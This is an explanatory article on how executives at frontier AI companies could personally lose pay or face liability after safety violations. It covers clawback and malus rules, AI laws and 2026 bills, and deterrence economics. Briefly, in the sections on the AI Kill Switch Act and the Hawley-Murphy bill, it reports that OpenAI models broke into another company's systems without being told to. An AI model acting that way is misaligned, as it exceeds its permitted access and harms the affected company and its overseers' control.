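# Personal financial penalties and clawbacks for executives after AI safety violations

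## How executives can be made to pay for misconduct

Executive pay penalties are laws and contract terms that make a company's executives lose their own money when the company does wrong. A board may cancel a promised bonus or demand the return of one it has paid. A regulator or court may fine the executive personally, and some governments can take away an official's pension after a criminal conviction. The usual alternative is to fine the company, but in practice shareholders bear that cost, and many of them had no part in the misconduct. The US Department of Justice's *The Criminal Division's Pilot Program Regarding Compensation Incentives and Clawbacks* (2023) gives this as a reason for shifting the cost to the people responsible.

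Legislators and regulators wrote most of the existing rules after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s and the banking crisis of 2008, so they deal mainly with company accounts and bank losses. In principle, the same penalties and clawbacks could apply to executives at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The misconduct would then be a safety violation, meaning a breach of a safety law, a regulator's order or the company's own published safety rules, whether or not harm follows.

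### One executive's pay for one year

In a hypothetical case, the chief executive of a US-listed company receives a $1 million salary for one year's work and a $1 million cash bonus, paid the following spring. The board also awards her a $1 million deferred bonus, payable in four years, and $6 million in shares that vest in four years. (Vesting is the point at which an employee's right to a share award or pension becomes unconditional.) She also earns another year's credit towards a pension. During that year she approves a product launch that breaks a safety rule, and nobody finds out until two years after the cash bonus is paid.

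Salary is the part of an executive's pay least likely to be clawed back. The company paid it monthly with no conditions attached, and pay-recovery rules mostly don't cover it.

If an executive received a cash bonus two years ago, only a clawback can recover it. In a clawback, the company or a regulator takes back pay that an executive has already received. She has paid tax on the money and may have spent it, and if she refuses to return it, the company has to sue. The US Department of Justice's *Corporate Enforcement Note* reports that companies told prosecutors such lawsuits can cost more than they bring in, and that employment law in some countries makes recovery hard even from staff convicted in court.

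A deferred bonus is much easier to take away. Deferred pay is pay that an employee earns now but receives years later, so that the company can withhold it if misconduct comes to light. The board can apply malus, which means reducing or cancelling awarded pay that has not yet vested or been paid out. The company does not have to recover any money, and an executive who thinks the decision is wrong is the one who has to go to court.

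Malus also works on the shares, because they have two years left before they vest. When the board discovers the launch, it can therefore cancel $7 million with a resolution, but it would have to fight to recover the other $1 million. If the launch had been discovered five years after the award, she would already have received the full $8 million, and the board could have recovered any of it only through clawback. Which tool the board can use depends on the detection lag, the time between a violation and its discovery.

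Pension forfeiture, the loss of some or all of a pension, usually follows conviction for a job-related offence, and the laws that provide for it are aimed at public employees. US federal law protects most vested pensions in private companies. Many senior executives also have a second, less secure pension that is only a promise by the company to pay. Economists call such pensions and deferred cash "inside debt", meaning money that a company owes its own executives. Executives lose this money only if the company goes bankrupt, but no one has to prove that they did anything wrong.

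A personal fine rests on personal liability, which is a legal duty on an individual executive, rather than the company, to pay a fine or damages or to serve a sentence. The fine is separate from her pay package, so it doesn't depend on whether her shares have vested, and she can pay it from her salary, her savings or the sale of her house. However, a statute has to make her personally liable, and a regulator or prosecutor has to prove the case.

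The analysis so far leaves out the shares she already owns. Suppose she founded the company and holds stock worth $2 billion. Malus and clawback can reach $8 million of her bonuses and share awards, which equals 0.4% of that holding. If the risky launch raises the share price by even 1%, she gains $20 million. A public employee whose largest asset is their pension would lose a much larger share of their wealth if it were forfeited.

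### The main pay-recovery rules

A board and an executive can agree to almost any malus and clawback terms. The most important part is the trigger, the event that must occur before the company can cancel or recover pay. Governments have also written triggers into law and regulation. Two of the US rules apply only after an accounting restatement, a company's formal correction of accounts it has already published.

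| Rule | Who is covered | Trigger | Years reached back | Fault required | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 304 (US, 2002) | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Restatement that results from misconduct | Pay received and share profits made in the 12 months after the faulty accounts came out | Misconduct at the company, not necessarily the executive's own | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
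| SEC Rule 10D-1 and exchange listing standards (US, 2022–2023) | Current and former executive officers of listed companies | Any qualifying restatement, whatever its cause | Three fiscal years | None | The company must recover the pay; the exchange can delist a company that does not |
| UK banker pay rules, as amended in October 2025 | Senior managers and other "material risk takers" at banks, building societies and the largest investment firms | Misconduct or a failure of risk management | Malus: at least four years of deferral. Clawback: longer, seven years from award under the rule introduced in 2015 | Own misconduct, or responsibility for the area that failed | The bank, under the supervision of two regulators |
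| Justice Department clawback pilot (US, 2023) | Employees who did wrong, and supervisors who knew | Criminal settlement or plea by the company | No fixed period | Wrongdoing, knowledge or wilful blindness | The company recovers the pay; prosecutors cut its fine |

Section 304 is the bluntest of these. Once misconduct has led to a restatement, the two top officers must repay all the bonuses, incentive pay and equity pay they received in the 12-month window, including whatever they would have earned on correct figures, according to OpenJurist's *15 USC 7243*. They must also hand over their profits from selling the company's shares in that window, and the SEC, which regulates US securities markets, may exempt anyone it sees fit, according to the copy of the statute in Justia's *Sec. 7243* (2018). The clause on share sales is unusual because it covers stock that was never part of the year's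 pay, though it would not affect a founder who kept her shares.

The statute does not specify whose misconduct counts. In *SEC v. Baker* (2012), a federal court in Texas agreed with the SEC that the two officers must repay even if they did nothing wrong themselves. The section was still in force with the same terms in April 2026, according to the copy in PolicyRisk's *§7243 Forfeiture of certain bonuses and profits*.

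Rule 10D-1 covers more people but takes less from each. Congress ordered the rule in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the SEC adopted it on 26 October 2022, according to the agency's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation*. It binds executives indirectly, by requiring stock exchanges to refuse a listing to any company that lacks a written recovery policy or fails to apply it. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq standards took effect on 2 October 2023, and companies had until 1 December to adopt a policy, Grant Thornton reports.

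The company must recover only the difference between what the executive received and what she would have received under the corrected accounts. If her $1 million cash bonus depended on revenue, and the corrected revenue would have earned her $700,000, she owes $300,000. Mayer Brown (2022) describes the rule as "no-fault", meaning she owes the money even if she did nothing wrong. Smaller corrections, known as "little r" restatements, trigger recovery as well as large ones. The rule covers only pay tied to a financial measure, so it excludes shares that vest over time and bonuses for meeting non-financial goals.

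### Why a safety failure does not trigger the US listing rule

Under Rule 10D-1, as described in the SEC fact sheet *Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation*, executives must return pay only when their company "is required to prepare an accounting restatement". If a chief executive's launch injured people, broke the company's published safety rules and halved the share price, the rule would not require her to return any pay as long as the accounts were correct. But she would have to give back part of her bonus if a clerk counted some revenue twice and the error led to a restatement, even if the launch was perfectly safe.

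A safety failure can trigger Rule 10D-1 only if it leads a company to correct its accounts, for example because the company should have recorded a loss for expected lawsuits and didn't. Section 304 has the same limit and applies only if there was also misconduct. A board may adopt a broader policy that covers safety failures directly, but neither rule requires it to. Because Rule 10D-1 works through the stock exchanges, it does not cover privately held companies, however large.

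### The British rules for bankers

British regulation requires banks to defer a large part of the bonuses of "material risk takers", staff whose decisions can seriously damage the firm. After misconduct or a failure of risk management, banks must cut those bonuses before they are paid (malus) or recover them afterwards (clawback), even if the bank has not restated its accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness, runs the regime with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices their behaviour. The regime also covers UK branches of foreign banks, according to A&O Shearman's *UK bankers' remuneration reform*, but exempts the smallest firms from malus and clawback.

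The regulators loosened the rules in October 2025. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) set a minimum deferral period of four years for everyone. Senior managers had previously waited up to seven years for their deferred bonuses, and the regulators had first proposed to shorten this to five. Banks can now pay deferred bonuses in instalments from the time of the award, whereas some senior managers used to receive nothing until the third year. A bank must defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that. It would therefore defer £468,000 of a £1 million bonus, compared with £600,000 under the old rules, which applied the higher rate to the whole sum. Banks may also apply the shorter periods to unvested awards from earlier years.

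The case for a minimum deferral period of four years rested on how long bad outcomes take to surface. In the PRA's analysis of recent years, 70% of the bad outcomes of risk-taking came to light within four years of the decision, and fewer than half within three, the period one respondent to the consultation had requested. About 30% therefore surface after the four-year minimum has ended, when the bank has nothing left to withhold from that award.

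The regulators accepted that risk because they thought other rules would contain it. They expect banks to freeze all vesting for anyone under investigation until it ends. Banks may also cut any unpaid bonus, even one for a different year from the misconduct. The Prudential Regulation Authority lists longer clawback periods among the remaining safeguards.

One change in the 2025 reform made the regime stricter by requiring banks, after a bad outcome, to consider cutting the pay of managers further up the chain as well as that of the person who made the decision. Several banks asked how serious an event must be, and how to treat a manager whose link to it is unclear. The PRA declined to set a threshold, saying that banks' businesses differ too much. British banks must therefore consider whether to cut a chief executive's pay for a subordinate's failure, but they have considerable discretion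 over the decision.

### The Justice Department's clawback programme

The last rule in the table applies to companies, not directly to executives. On 15 March 2023 the Criminal Division of the US Department of Justice began a three-year pilot for companies that settle or plead guilty in criminal cases. Each company had to build compliance with the law into its bonus system and report on this every year. It could also earn a lower fine by taking pay away from employees who took part in the wrongdoing and from supervisors who knew of it or were wilfully blind (meaning that they deliberately avoided finding out), but not from supervisors who were merely careless.

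A company can gain financially by recovering money from its executives. Suppose a company faces a fine of $50 million and tries to recover $4 million from them. It pays $46 million at once. If it has recovered $3 million by the end of the settlement period, it owes the remaining $1 million. If it tried in good faith but recovered nothing, prosecutors may forgive up to a quarter of the $4 million, so it owes at least $3 million more. If it recovers the full $4 million, it keeps that money and its fine falls by the same amount, which the Department of Justice calls "a double savings".

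Halfway through the US Justice Department's pilot, sixteen companies had accepted the bonus conditions and three had earned fine reductions: the chemicals company Albemarle, the software company SAP and TD Bank. All three had withheld pay rather than clawed back bonuses already paid, and SAP had to defend even its withholding in court. Albemarle could act quickly because it already had a procedure for freezing the bonuses of suspects, their direct supervisors and people who had ignored warning signs. Three cases are few, but they fit what companies and lawyers had told the department beforehand, that withholding pay is simpler than recovering it.

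The status of the pilot programme in late 2026 is unclear. Its three-year term ended in March 2026. On 10 March, days before the term ended, the Department of Justice issued a single enforcement policy for all its criminal work, replacing the corporate enforcement policies of its separate branches, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). It is debatable whether the new policy also replaces the pilot, because the memorandum that created the pilot treats it as separate from the Criminal Division's enforcement policy. The department's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement* page lists both the pilot and the new policy and mentions neither an extension nor an end. Either way, National Law Review's overview *DOJ Corporate Fraud Enforcement* (October 2026) advises boards that prosecutors still expect "disciplinary and financial measures against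 responsible individuals".

This is the only one of the three US rules whose trigger is unrelated to financial accounts. It still requires a crime, and a company that breaks its own safety policy has not necessarily committed one.

Long before any of these rules, American courts developed the faithless-servant doctrine, under which an employee who is disloyal to an employer forfeits the pay earned while disloyal. A company can use it without a clawback clause, but it applies much better to an executive who took bribes or stole from the company than to one who cut corners on safety to increase the company's profits.

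### Indemnification and insurance

A penalty deters an executive only if the executive pays it, and two common arrangements can shift the cost to someone else. Indemnification is a company's promise to cover legal costs, settlements or penalties that fall on its executives. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance is a policy the company buys to pay claims made against its leaders.

Rule 10D-1, as reproduced by PwC, prohibits a listed company from indemnifying any current or former executive officer "against the loss of erroneously awarded compensation". The SEC applies the ban to insurance premiums as well, so an executive may buy a policy against clawback with her own money, but the company may not pay for it or reimburse her. Section 304 contains no explicit ban on indemnification, but in *Cohen v. Viray* (2010) a federal appeals court threw out a settlement in which a company had agreed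 to indemnify two former officers against repayment under that section.

These bans cover only the pay recovered under the two rules, not a personal fine for a safety violation or the cost of defending against one. Whether a company or its insurer may pay those depends on the statute that creates the fine, the company law of the state of incorporation and the wording of the policy. Where all three permit it, the shareholders or the insurer will pay a penalty intended for the executive.

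## What AI laws, proposals and company rules ask of executives personally

The main AI safety laws in the United States and Europe fine companies but not their chief executives. China does fine managers personally, but under a cybersecurity law that deals more with networks and data than with how AI models behave. Several 2026 proposals in Congress would send people to prison. British regulators penalise bank executives by making them lose pay, which is a penalty between a company fine and a prison sentence. American legislators have so far shown little interest in applying it to AI.

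### AI laws already enacted

| Law | Who pays | Maximum fine | Can it reach an executive's own money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | The provider of the AI system or model, or another business responsible for it | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned uses of AI; €15 million or 3% for providers of general-purpose models (whichever is higher) | Only if she is the provider herself |
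| California's SB 53 (2025) | Large frontier developers | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No |
| China's Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026 | Network operators and the managers directly responsible | 10 million yuan for the company, 1 million yuan for a manager | Yes, for failures of network security |

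Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models, and Article 99 sets the fines for most other breaches. A provider can be a person or a company, so a programmer who releases a model under his own name could be fined personally. When OpenAI releases a model, the company is the provider and its chief executive owes nothing. Article 99 leaves the detailed penalty rules to national governments, so a member state could in principle add fines for managers.

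SB 53 comes closest to punishing safety violations themselves. It requires large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty from a company that breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue. The company would pay it, so the hypothetical executive described earlier, whose cash bonus is also $1 million, would lose money only through her shares.

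The Chinese law is the only one of the four with a fine for individuals. The top fine, 1 million yuan (roughly $140,000), applies to the most serious failures, such as one that disables critical infrastructure. The 2026 amendment added an article on AI, which commits the government to support research and strengthen its monitoring of AI risks but gives developers no specific duty that a manager could be fined for neglecting. An AI company has to secure its networks like any other operator, so its managers could be fined after a serious breach, but probably not for releasing a dangerous model.

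State officials can also try to sue executives under laws not written for AI. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under a consumer-protection theory, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The law firm expects other states to draft their own versions of the suit. The remedies it lists are court orders, such as a ban on developing new models without third-party-approved safety guardrails. These orders would cost Altman money only indirectly.

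### Bills that would fine the company

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it after a serious incident. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines such incidents to include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage.

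Under the bill, a company that broke the general rules would owe up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order would owe up to $20 million a day. The Secretary could impose these penalties only on a "covered entity", a company that operates the system, offers it to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The bill contains no fines for officers.

Even so, a fine of this size might cost a founder more than losing her bonuses would. Suppose the founder in the earlier example, who has $2 billion of stock, owns 2% of a company worth $100 billion. If the company defied a shutdown order for 30 days, it would owe up to $600 million, and her share of that loss would be up to $12 million. Malus and clawback together could take at most $8 million from her. A salaried head of safety who owned no stock would lose nothing from the fine.

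But $12 million is only 0.6% of the founder's holding. If keeping the model running for those 30 days added more than 0.6% to the company's value, she would still make money overall. A fine on the company lowers the value of her shares, which a pay penalty cannot do, but profits from the violation also raise that value.

The Secretary would have some discretion over the amount but would have to consider the company's culpability, its good-faith efforts to comply, whether it disclosed the violation and "any other factor that justice may require". Although the bill does not require it, that last factor could allow a discount for a company that had recovered pay from the executives responsible, as the Justice Department's pilot does in criminal cases.

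A separate Senate proposal would impose a "duty of care", a general obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Under the version Reuters described in September, the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking such steps and send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, republished in Ya Libnan, 2026). The negotiators included two Republicans, majority leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They were also discussing a clause to stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, which could weaken the California and New York laws.

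The duty would fall on companies, but it might still affect executives indirectly, because a written record of a company's promises makes it easier to show later who broke them.

Some proposals are less clear about who pays. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill would fine "a person" at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced AI system without meeting the bill's requirements. In federal statutes, "person" normally covers both companies and individuals, so the wording alone doesn't exclude executives. But the company normally deploys the system, and a prosecutor would have to argue that the chief executive had deployed it too. Anyone who wants executives to pay would do better to name executives in the text.

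The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from the summer of 2026, focuses on finding problems early. It would require developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Licensed outside bodies would assess very large developers' governance practices as well as their safety frameworks (U.S. House of Representatives, *The Frontier Act*, 2026). Such reports and audits could reveal problems sooner, while more of an executive's pay can still be reduced through malus.

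### Proposals that threaten individuals with prison

In October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by logging into websites and running code. The bill would make an agent's developer criminally and civilly liable for hacking if the developer knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack and didn't add reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. People or businesses that knowingly run an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused damage.

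The bill's two sponsors have described its targets differently. Hawley wrote in an op-ed that he wanted "to make the corporations liable for the actions of their agents", and he spoke of letting prosecutors charge companies, MeriTalk reported. Murphy said the heads of big AI companies would have to develop AI responsibly "or face prison time".

Nobody can imprison a company, so Murphy's account is right only if prosecutors can charge individuals. They might be able to because the word "developer" covers a person as well as a firm, or because ordinary criminal law already lets them charge an executive who took part in the offence. In the second case, the bill would add much less to an executive's personal risk than Murphy suggests. Prosecutors would have to connect the executive to the decision to leave out the safeguards, and many people share such decisions in a large company.

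A law that punishes only executives who knew of a danger gives them a reason to avoid hearing about it. Because the Hawley-Murphy standard includes the phrase "had reason to know", a developer could not escape liability by arranging to stay ignorant, at least where the warning signs were plain.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would prohibit anyone from developing AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. A company that violated the ban or the pause would face what Sanders and Casar call "the corporate death penalty", and a person could receive up to 20 years in prison. They compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

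Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who co-sponsored that bill, plans to introduce another. It would make it a crime for AI developers to switch off safety features such as kill switches and activity logs, or to knowingly deploy an unauthorised system, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. Crowell & Moring describe the people at risk of prosecution as "AI company employees". But the person who switches off a logging system is usually an engineer, and the executive who set an impossible deadline may never have touched it. Unless the final text also covers people who order or tolerate such acts, it could punish someone with little power over the company's safety.

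Prison avoids the problem of the large shareholding, because a billionaire loses as much time to a year's sentence as a clerk does. But prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and juries and judges are unlikely to imprison anyone for a late incident report or a skipped test. The proposals therefore leave many ordinary safety violations for which the company might be fined but no individual would pay anything.

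### Prospects in the new Congress

None of these proposals had become law by late November 2026. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists that bill as "In Committee", and on 18 November Crowell & Moring included it among the measures whose sponsors meant to pursue them in the next Congress. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright was still describing what the Hawley-Murphy bill would do "if it passes". Khanna had not yet introduced his bill. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

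Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, was reworking the bill and might go ahead without her Republican co-author. Other Democrats were preparing bills on testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

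President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation and could veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Hawley's support shows that some Republicans would vote for liability rules, but he is at odds with much of his party on this. A federal law that makes AI executives pay personally therefore looks unlikely before the next president takes office in 2029, unless another serious incident changes Republican minds.

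### The argument over personal liability

Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded the hair-growth supplement company Nutrafol and now invests in AI companies including Anthropic and xAI, has made one of the clearest cases for personal liability. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026), he argues that AI leaders can make billions from decisions that endanger the public while risking nothing of their own. Fines on their companies are often so small relative to revenue that they become a routine expense.

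US courts have held food and drug executives responsible for violations they neither committed nor knew about. Tsetis says that his own legal exposure at Nutrafol changed how he worked. He had a checklist of what to test, but the fear of personal liability made him worry about risks that weren't on it. He made sure that bad news reached him early, and he was more willing to delay a product even when money was at stake.

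This is one founder's memory of his own conduct, and it doesn't show what he would have done without the threat. A supplement company also depends on customers who can easily stop buying, so he had commercial reasons to be careful. His investments are mixed evidence of his sincerity. He would gain if personal liability made the public trust AI more, and as a shareholder he would rather see an executive pay a penalty than the company. But he wants individuals to face consequences in addition to the company, which could make his investments less valuable.

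Tsetis would punish executives who release a system they know poses serious risks, who underfund their safety teams or ignore those teams' warnings, or who hide problems from regulators and the public. He would not punish executives for every failure, because no one can guarantee that an AI system is safe. He does not say whether the penalties should be civil or criminal, and an insurer or the company might pay a civil one.

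The public objections to AI liability in 2026 mostly concern companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against measures that would "smother American innovation" and lose the race with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compared the Hawley-Murphy plan to making car manufacturers pay when a robber escapes in one of their cars. That comparison works for a criminal who uses an AI model as a tool, but it works badly for the case that prompted the bill, in which an agent broke into a computer system without being told to.

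Darryl Slabe, a researcher on AI liability, favours criminal liability for companies but makes a more careful version of the objection in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026). Under his proposal, a company would be guilty if its AI system caused serious harm, unless it could prove that it had taken reasonable precautions. He models the offence on a British law under which a large organisation commits a crime if it fails to prevent fraud by people acting for it. Without the precautions defence, he argues, the law would convict careful laboratories along with negligent ones and so deter useful work. Speakers at a congressional panel in October similarly warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent did something illegal (Keith, 2026, *Panel*).

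The same worry is stronger when an individual has to pay. A company can spread the cost of an honest mistake over many products and thousands of shareholders, but an executive can't. If she could lose her career and savings because a reasonable judgement turned out badly, she might refuse the job, and the person who took it instead might be worse at imagining what could go wrong. A careful executive without much wealth would have the most reason to leave, while a founder with billions could afford to stay.

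Under Tsetis's limits, an executive who funds her safety team, listens to it and tells regulators the truth would not be punished for a bad outcome, which answers much of this objection. But it is hard to decide afterwards whether she "ignored" a warning or considered it and reasonably disagreed. Safety teams at frontier developers deal with risks that nobody has measured well, and after a disaster almost any overruled memo will look like a warning she should have heeded. Slabe's defence would help, because the court would look at the precautions taken rather than the result. It would work best if the executive had written down her reasons at the time.

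### What the companies have agreed to

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of several large AI companies signed an accord at the White House. According to Tsetis, it commits them to internal risk controls, independent audits and board-level oversight of safety. The commitments are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding". *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, replied at a hearing the next day that companies could choose to stop being morally bound. The accord sets no pay penalty for a breach, so executives would keep their bonuses and shares if their companies abandoned the commitments.

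Trump defended the arrangement by saying that the executives already have enough to lose. "Their companies are at stake, if something goes wrong", he told reporters, according to Common Dreams. A founder whose fortune is in company stock would indeed lose far more from a collapse in its price than any board could take from her pay. But the share price falls only by what investors expect the company itself to lose. If an AI system did $500 billion of damage and the company was worth $100 billion, shareholders could lose at most $100 billion, and other people would bear the rest.

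SB 53 requires large AI companies to publish a safety framework and fines them for breaking it, so Tsetis is no longer quite right to call their frameworks voluntary too. A board could write into an executive's contract that she loses unvested shares if she causes a breach of the framework. A listed company such as Google's parent, Alphabet, could add a safety clause to the recovery policy it already has under Rule 10D-1, while a privately held developer would have to write a policy from scratch.

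OpenAI once had a contract term that went further than malus. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity that had already vested. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the organised share sales that let staff turn their equity into cash. Altman said the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and the provision should not have been in its documents. OpenAI then dropped the provision and released former employees from the agreements.

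The episode shows that an AI company can write a contract that puts vested equity at risk, although no court decided whether this one was enforceable. Even a large potential loss did not make everyone sign. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused, although by his account the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

A board could reuse such a clause with a safety violation as the trigger instead of a refusal to sign. This would be easiest with new equity grants, because the company can set the terms before it hands over the shares. A founder who already owns her stock outright would have to agree to put it at risk, and if she also controls the board, nobody at the company can force her to agree.

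## What the theory of deterrence predicts

To deter a safety violation, a board must put more of an executive's money at risk than she stands to gain, and raise that amount further to account for the chance that the violation is never discovered. Economists have analysed this kind of choice since Gary Becker's 1968 essay on the economics of crime. Their reasoning explains much of the difference in incentives between a public employee with a pension and an executive with a large shareholding.

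### How large a penalty has to be

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that essay, treats an offence as a choice like any other. A person breaks the law if she expects to end up better off than she would by spending her time and money on something else. Call her gain b, the penalty S and the probability that she pays it p. If she cares only about the average outcome, the penalty deters her when

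p × S > b

To deter a violation, the penalty has to exceed the executive's gain divided by the probability of punishment. If a violation earns her $1,000 and has a 25% chance of being punished, the penalty has to be more than $4,000.

A regulator could save money by catching fewer people and punishing them more harshly. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) points out that a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection deters as well as a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance. The lower detection rate requires fewer inspectors, but this approach works only if offenders can pay the larger fine. *The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974) assumes that a fine above an offender's resources deters no more than one that takes everything she has, because nobody can collect the rest.

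Deterrence depends on an executive's chance of paying the penalty, which can be much lower than the chance of an investigation. In *Corruption Lecture 2*, a set of MIT teaching slides, Olken describes his experiment in Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing funds by about 8 percentage points, but an estimated 19% still disappeared. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly missing receipts and badly run tenders, and seldom the proof of theft that a prosecutor would need. The chance of a penalty for a safety violation at an AI company could be similarly low even if half the engineers knew about the violation, because someone would still have to prove who approved it.

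### Deferred pay as a bond

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, turned to officials who might take bribes. One of their proposals was to pay such officials so well that losing the job would hurt more than a bribe would help. In Olken's summary of the model, an official earns a wage w, could earn v elsewhere and can take a bribe b. If her employer catches her, she loses both the bribe and the job and earns v. Honesty is the better choice when

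w − v ≥ b × (1 − p) ÷ p

The multiplier is slightly smaller than in Becker's inequality because this official doesn't keep the bribe when her employer catches her.

Suppose an employee works for two years and is offered a $50,000 bribe each year, with a 10% chance of losing her job if she accepts. She could earn $60,000 elsewhere, and the interest rate is 10%. The employer has to work out her second-year pay first, because she risks losing that pay if she accepts a bribe in the first year.

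In the second year she has no later job to lose, so that year's pay has to deter her by itself. The formula gives a premium of $50,000 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or $450,000, on top of the $60,000. In the first year, losing her job would also cost her the second year's premium, worth $409,091 in the first year, so the first year's premium only has to be the remaining $40,909.

Together the two premiums are worth $450,000 in first-year money. Becker and Stigler suggested recovering this by charging the official an entrance fee of the same amount, so that she earns no more than she would elsewhere. The fee works like a bond, because she pays $450,000 at the start, receives a year's interest on it and gets the $450,000 back at the end if she has stayed honest. Lang (1987), in *Why Was There Mandatory Retirement?*, derives the same pattern for a longer career, in which workers collect interest while employed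 and the principal when they retire.

Few people can hand over $450,000 on their first day. Deferred pay has much the same effect without a deposit, because the money the employer holds back serves as the bond. The employer has to hold it until after the executive's last opportunity to misbehave. In Lang's model, every worker shirks in the final period unless a payment is still to come, so he makes that payment a pension. *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct* (Johnsen and Marcus, 2020) applies related reasoning to police officers.

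A bond also gives the employer a reason to cheat. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) points out that an employer who holds a large bond can falsely accuse an honest worker and keep the money. Sending forfeited bonds to charity doesn't solve this, because the employer can still threaten forfeiture to make the worker accept worse terms. A board in a dispute with its chief executive could use a vague safety clause in the same way, so a safety clawback probably needs an independent body to decide whether a violation took place.

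### An official's pension and an executive's shares

Suppose someone offers a $50,000 bribe to an official with a $1 million pension, and she has a 10% chance of losing the pension if she accepts. Her expected loss is $100,000, twice the bribe, so the pension deters her. It would still deter her if the chance were only 6%.

Suppose an executive holds $500 million in shares. If she releases a new AI model before the company finishes its safety tests, the shares will rise by 4% and she'll gain $20 million. The early release also carries a 20% chance that she'll lose an $8 million deferred bonus, so her expected loss is $1.6 million, or 8% of her gain. Better enforcement alone wouldn't deter her, because she would be $12 million ahead even if she were certain to lose the bonus. With a 20% chance of being penalized, the penalty would have to be at least $100 million ($20 million ÷ 0.2) to deter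 her, leaving aside any later fall in the share price.

If the official also has $200,000 in savings, the bribe equals 4.2% of her wealth, close to the 3.9% that the early release earns the executive. The executive is twice as likely to pay the penalty, but she could lose only a bonus worth 1.6% of her wealth, while the official could lose a pension worth 83% of hers. That difference is why the pension deters and the bonus doesn't.

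Most people also dislike risk, and this widens the gap. Becker's full model compares satisfaction instead of dollars. A person offends if

p × U(Y − S) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

is greater than the satisfaction she would get from staying honest, where Y is what she has if she offends and pays nothing, and U is the satisfaction she gets from a given amount of money. Suppose every doubling of wealth adds the same satisfaction. The official would then refuse any bribe below about $168,000, instead of $100,000, because losing the pension would leave her close to poor. The executive's threshold would rise from $1.6 million to about $1.61 million. Losing $8 million would barely change her life, so her dislike of risk adds almost nothing.

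Some people enjoy risk, and they may be more common among founders of AI companies than in most professions. Becker shows that such people respond more to a rise in the probability of punishment than to an equal percentage rise in its size. A more likely penalty would therefore deter them more than a harsher one with the same average cost.

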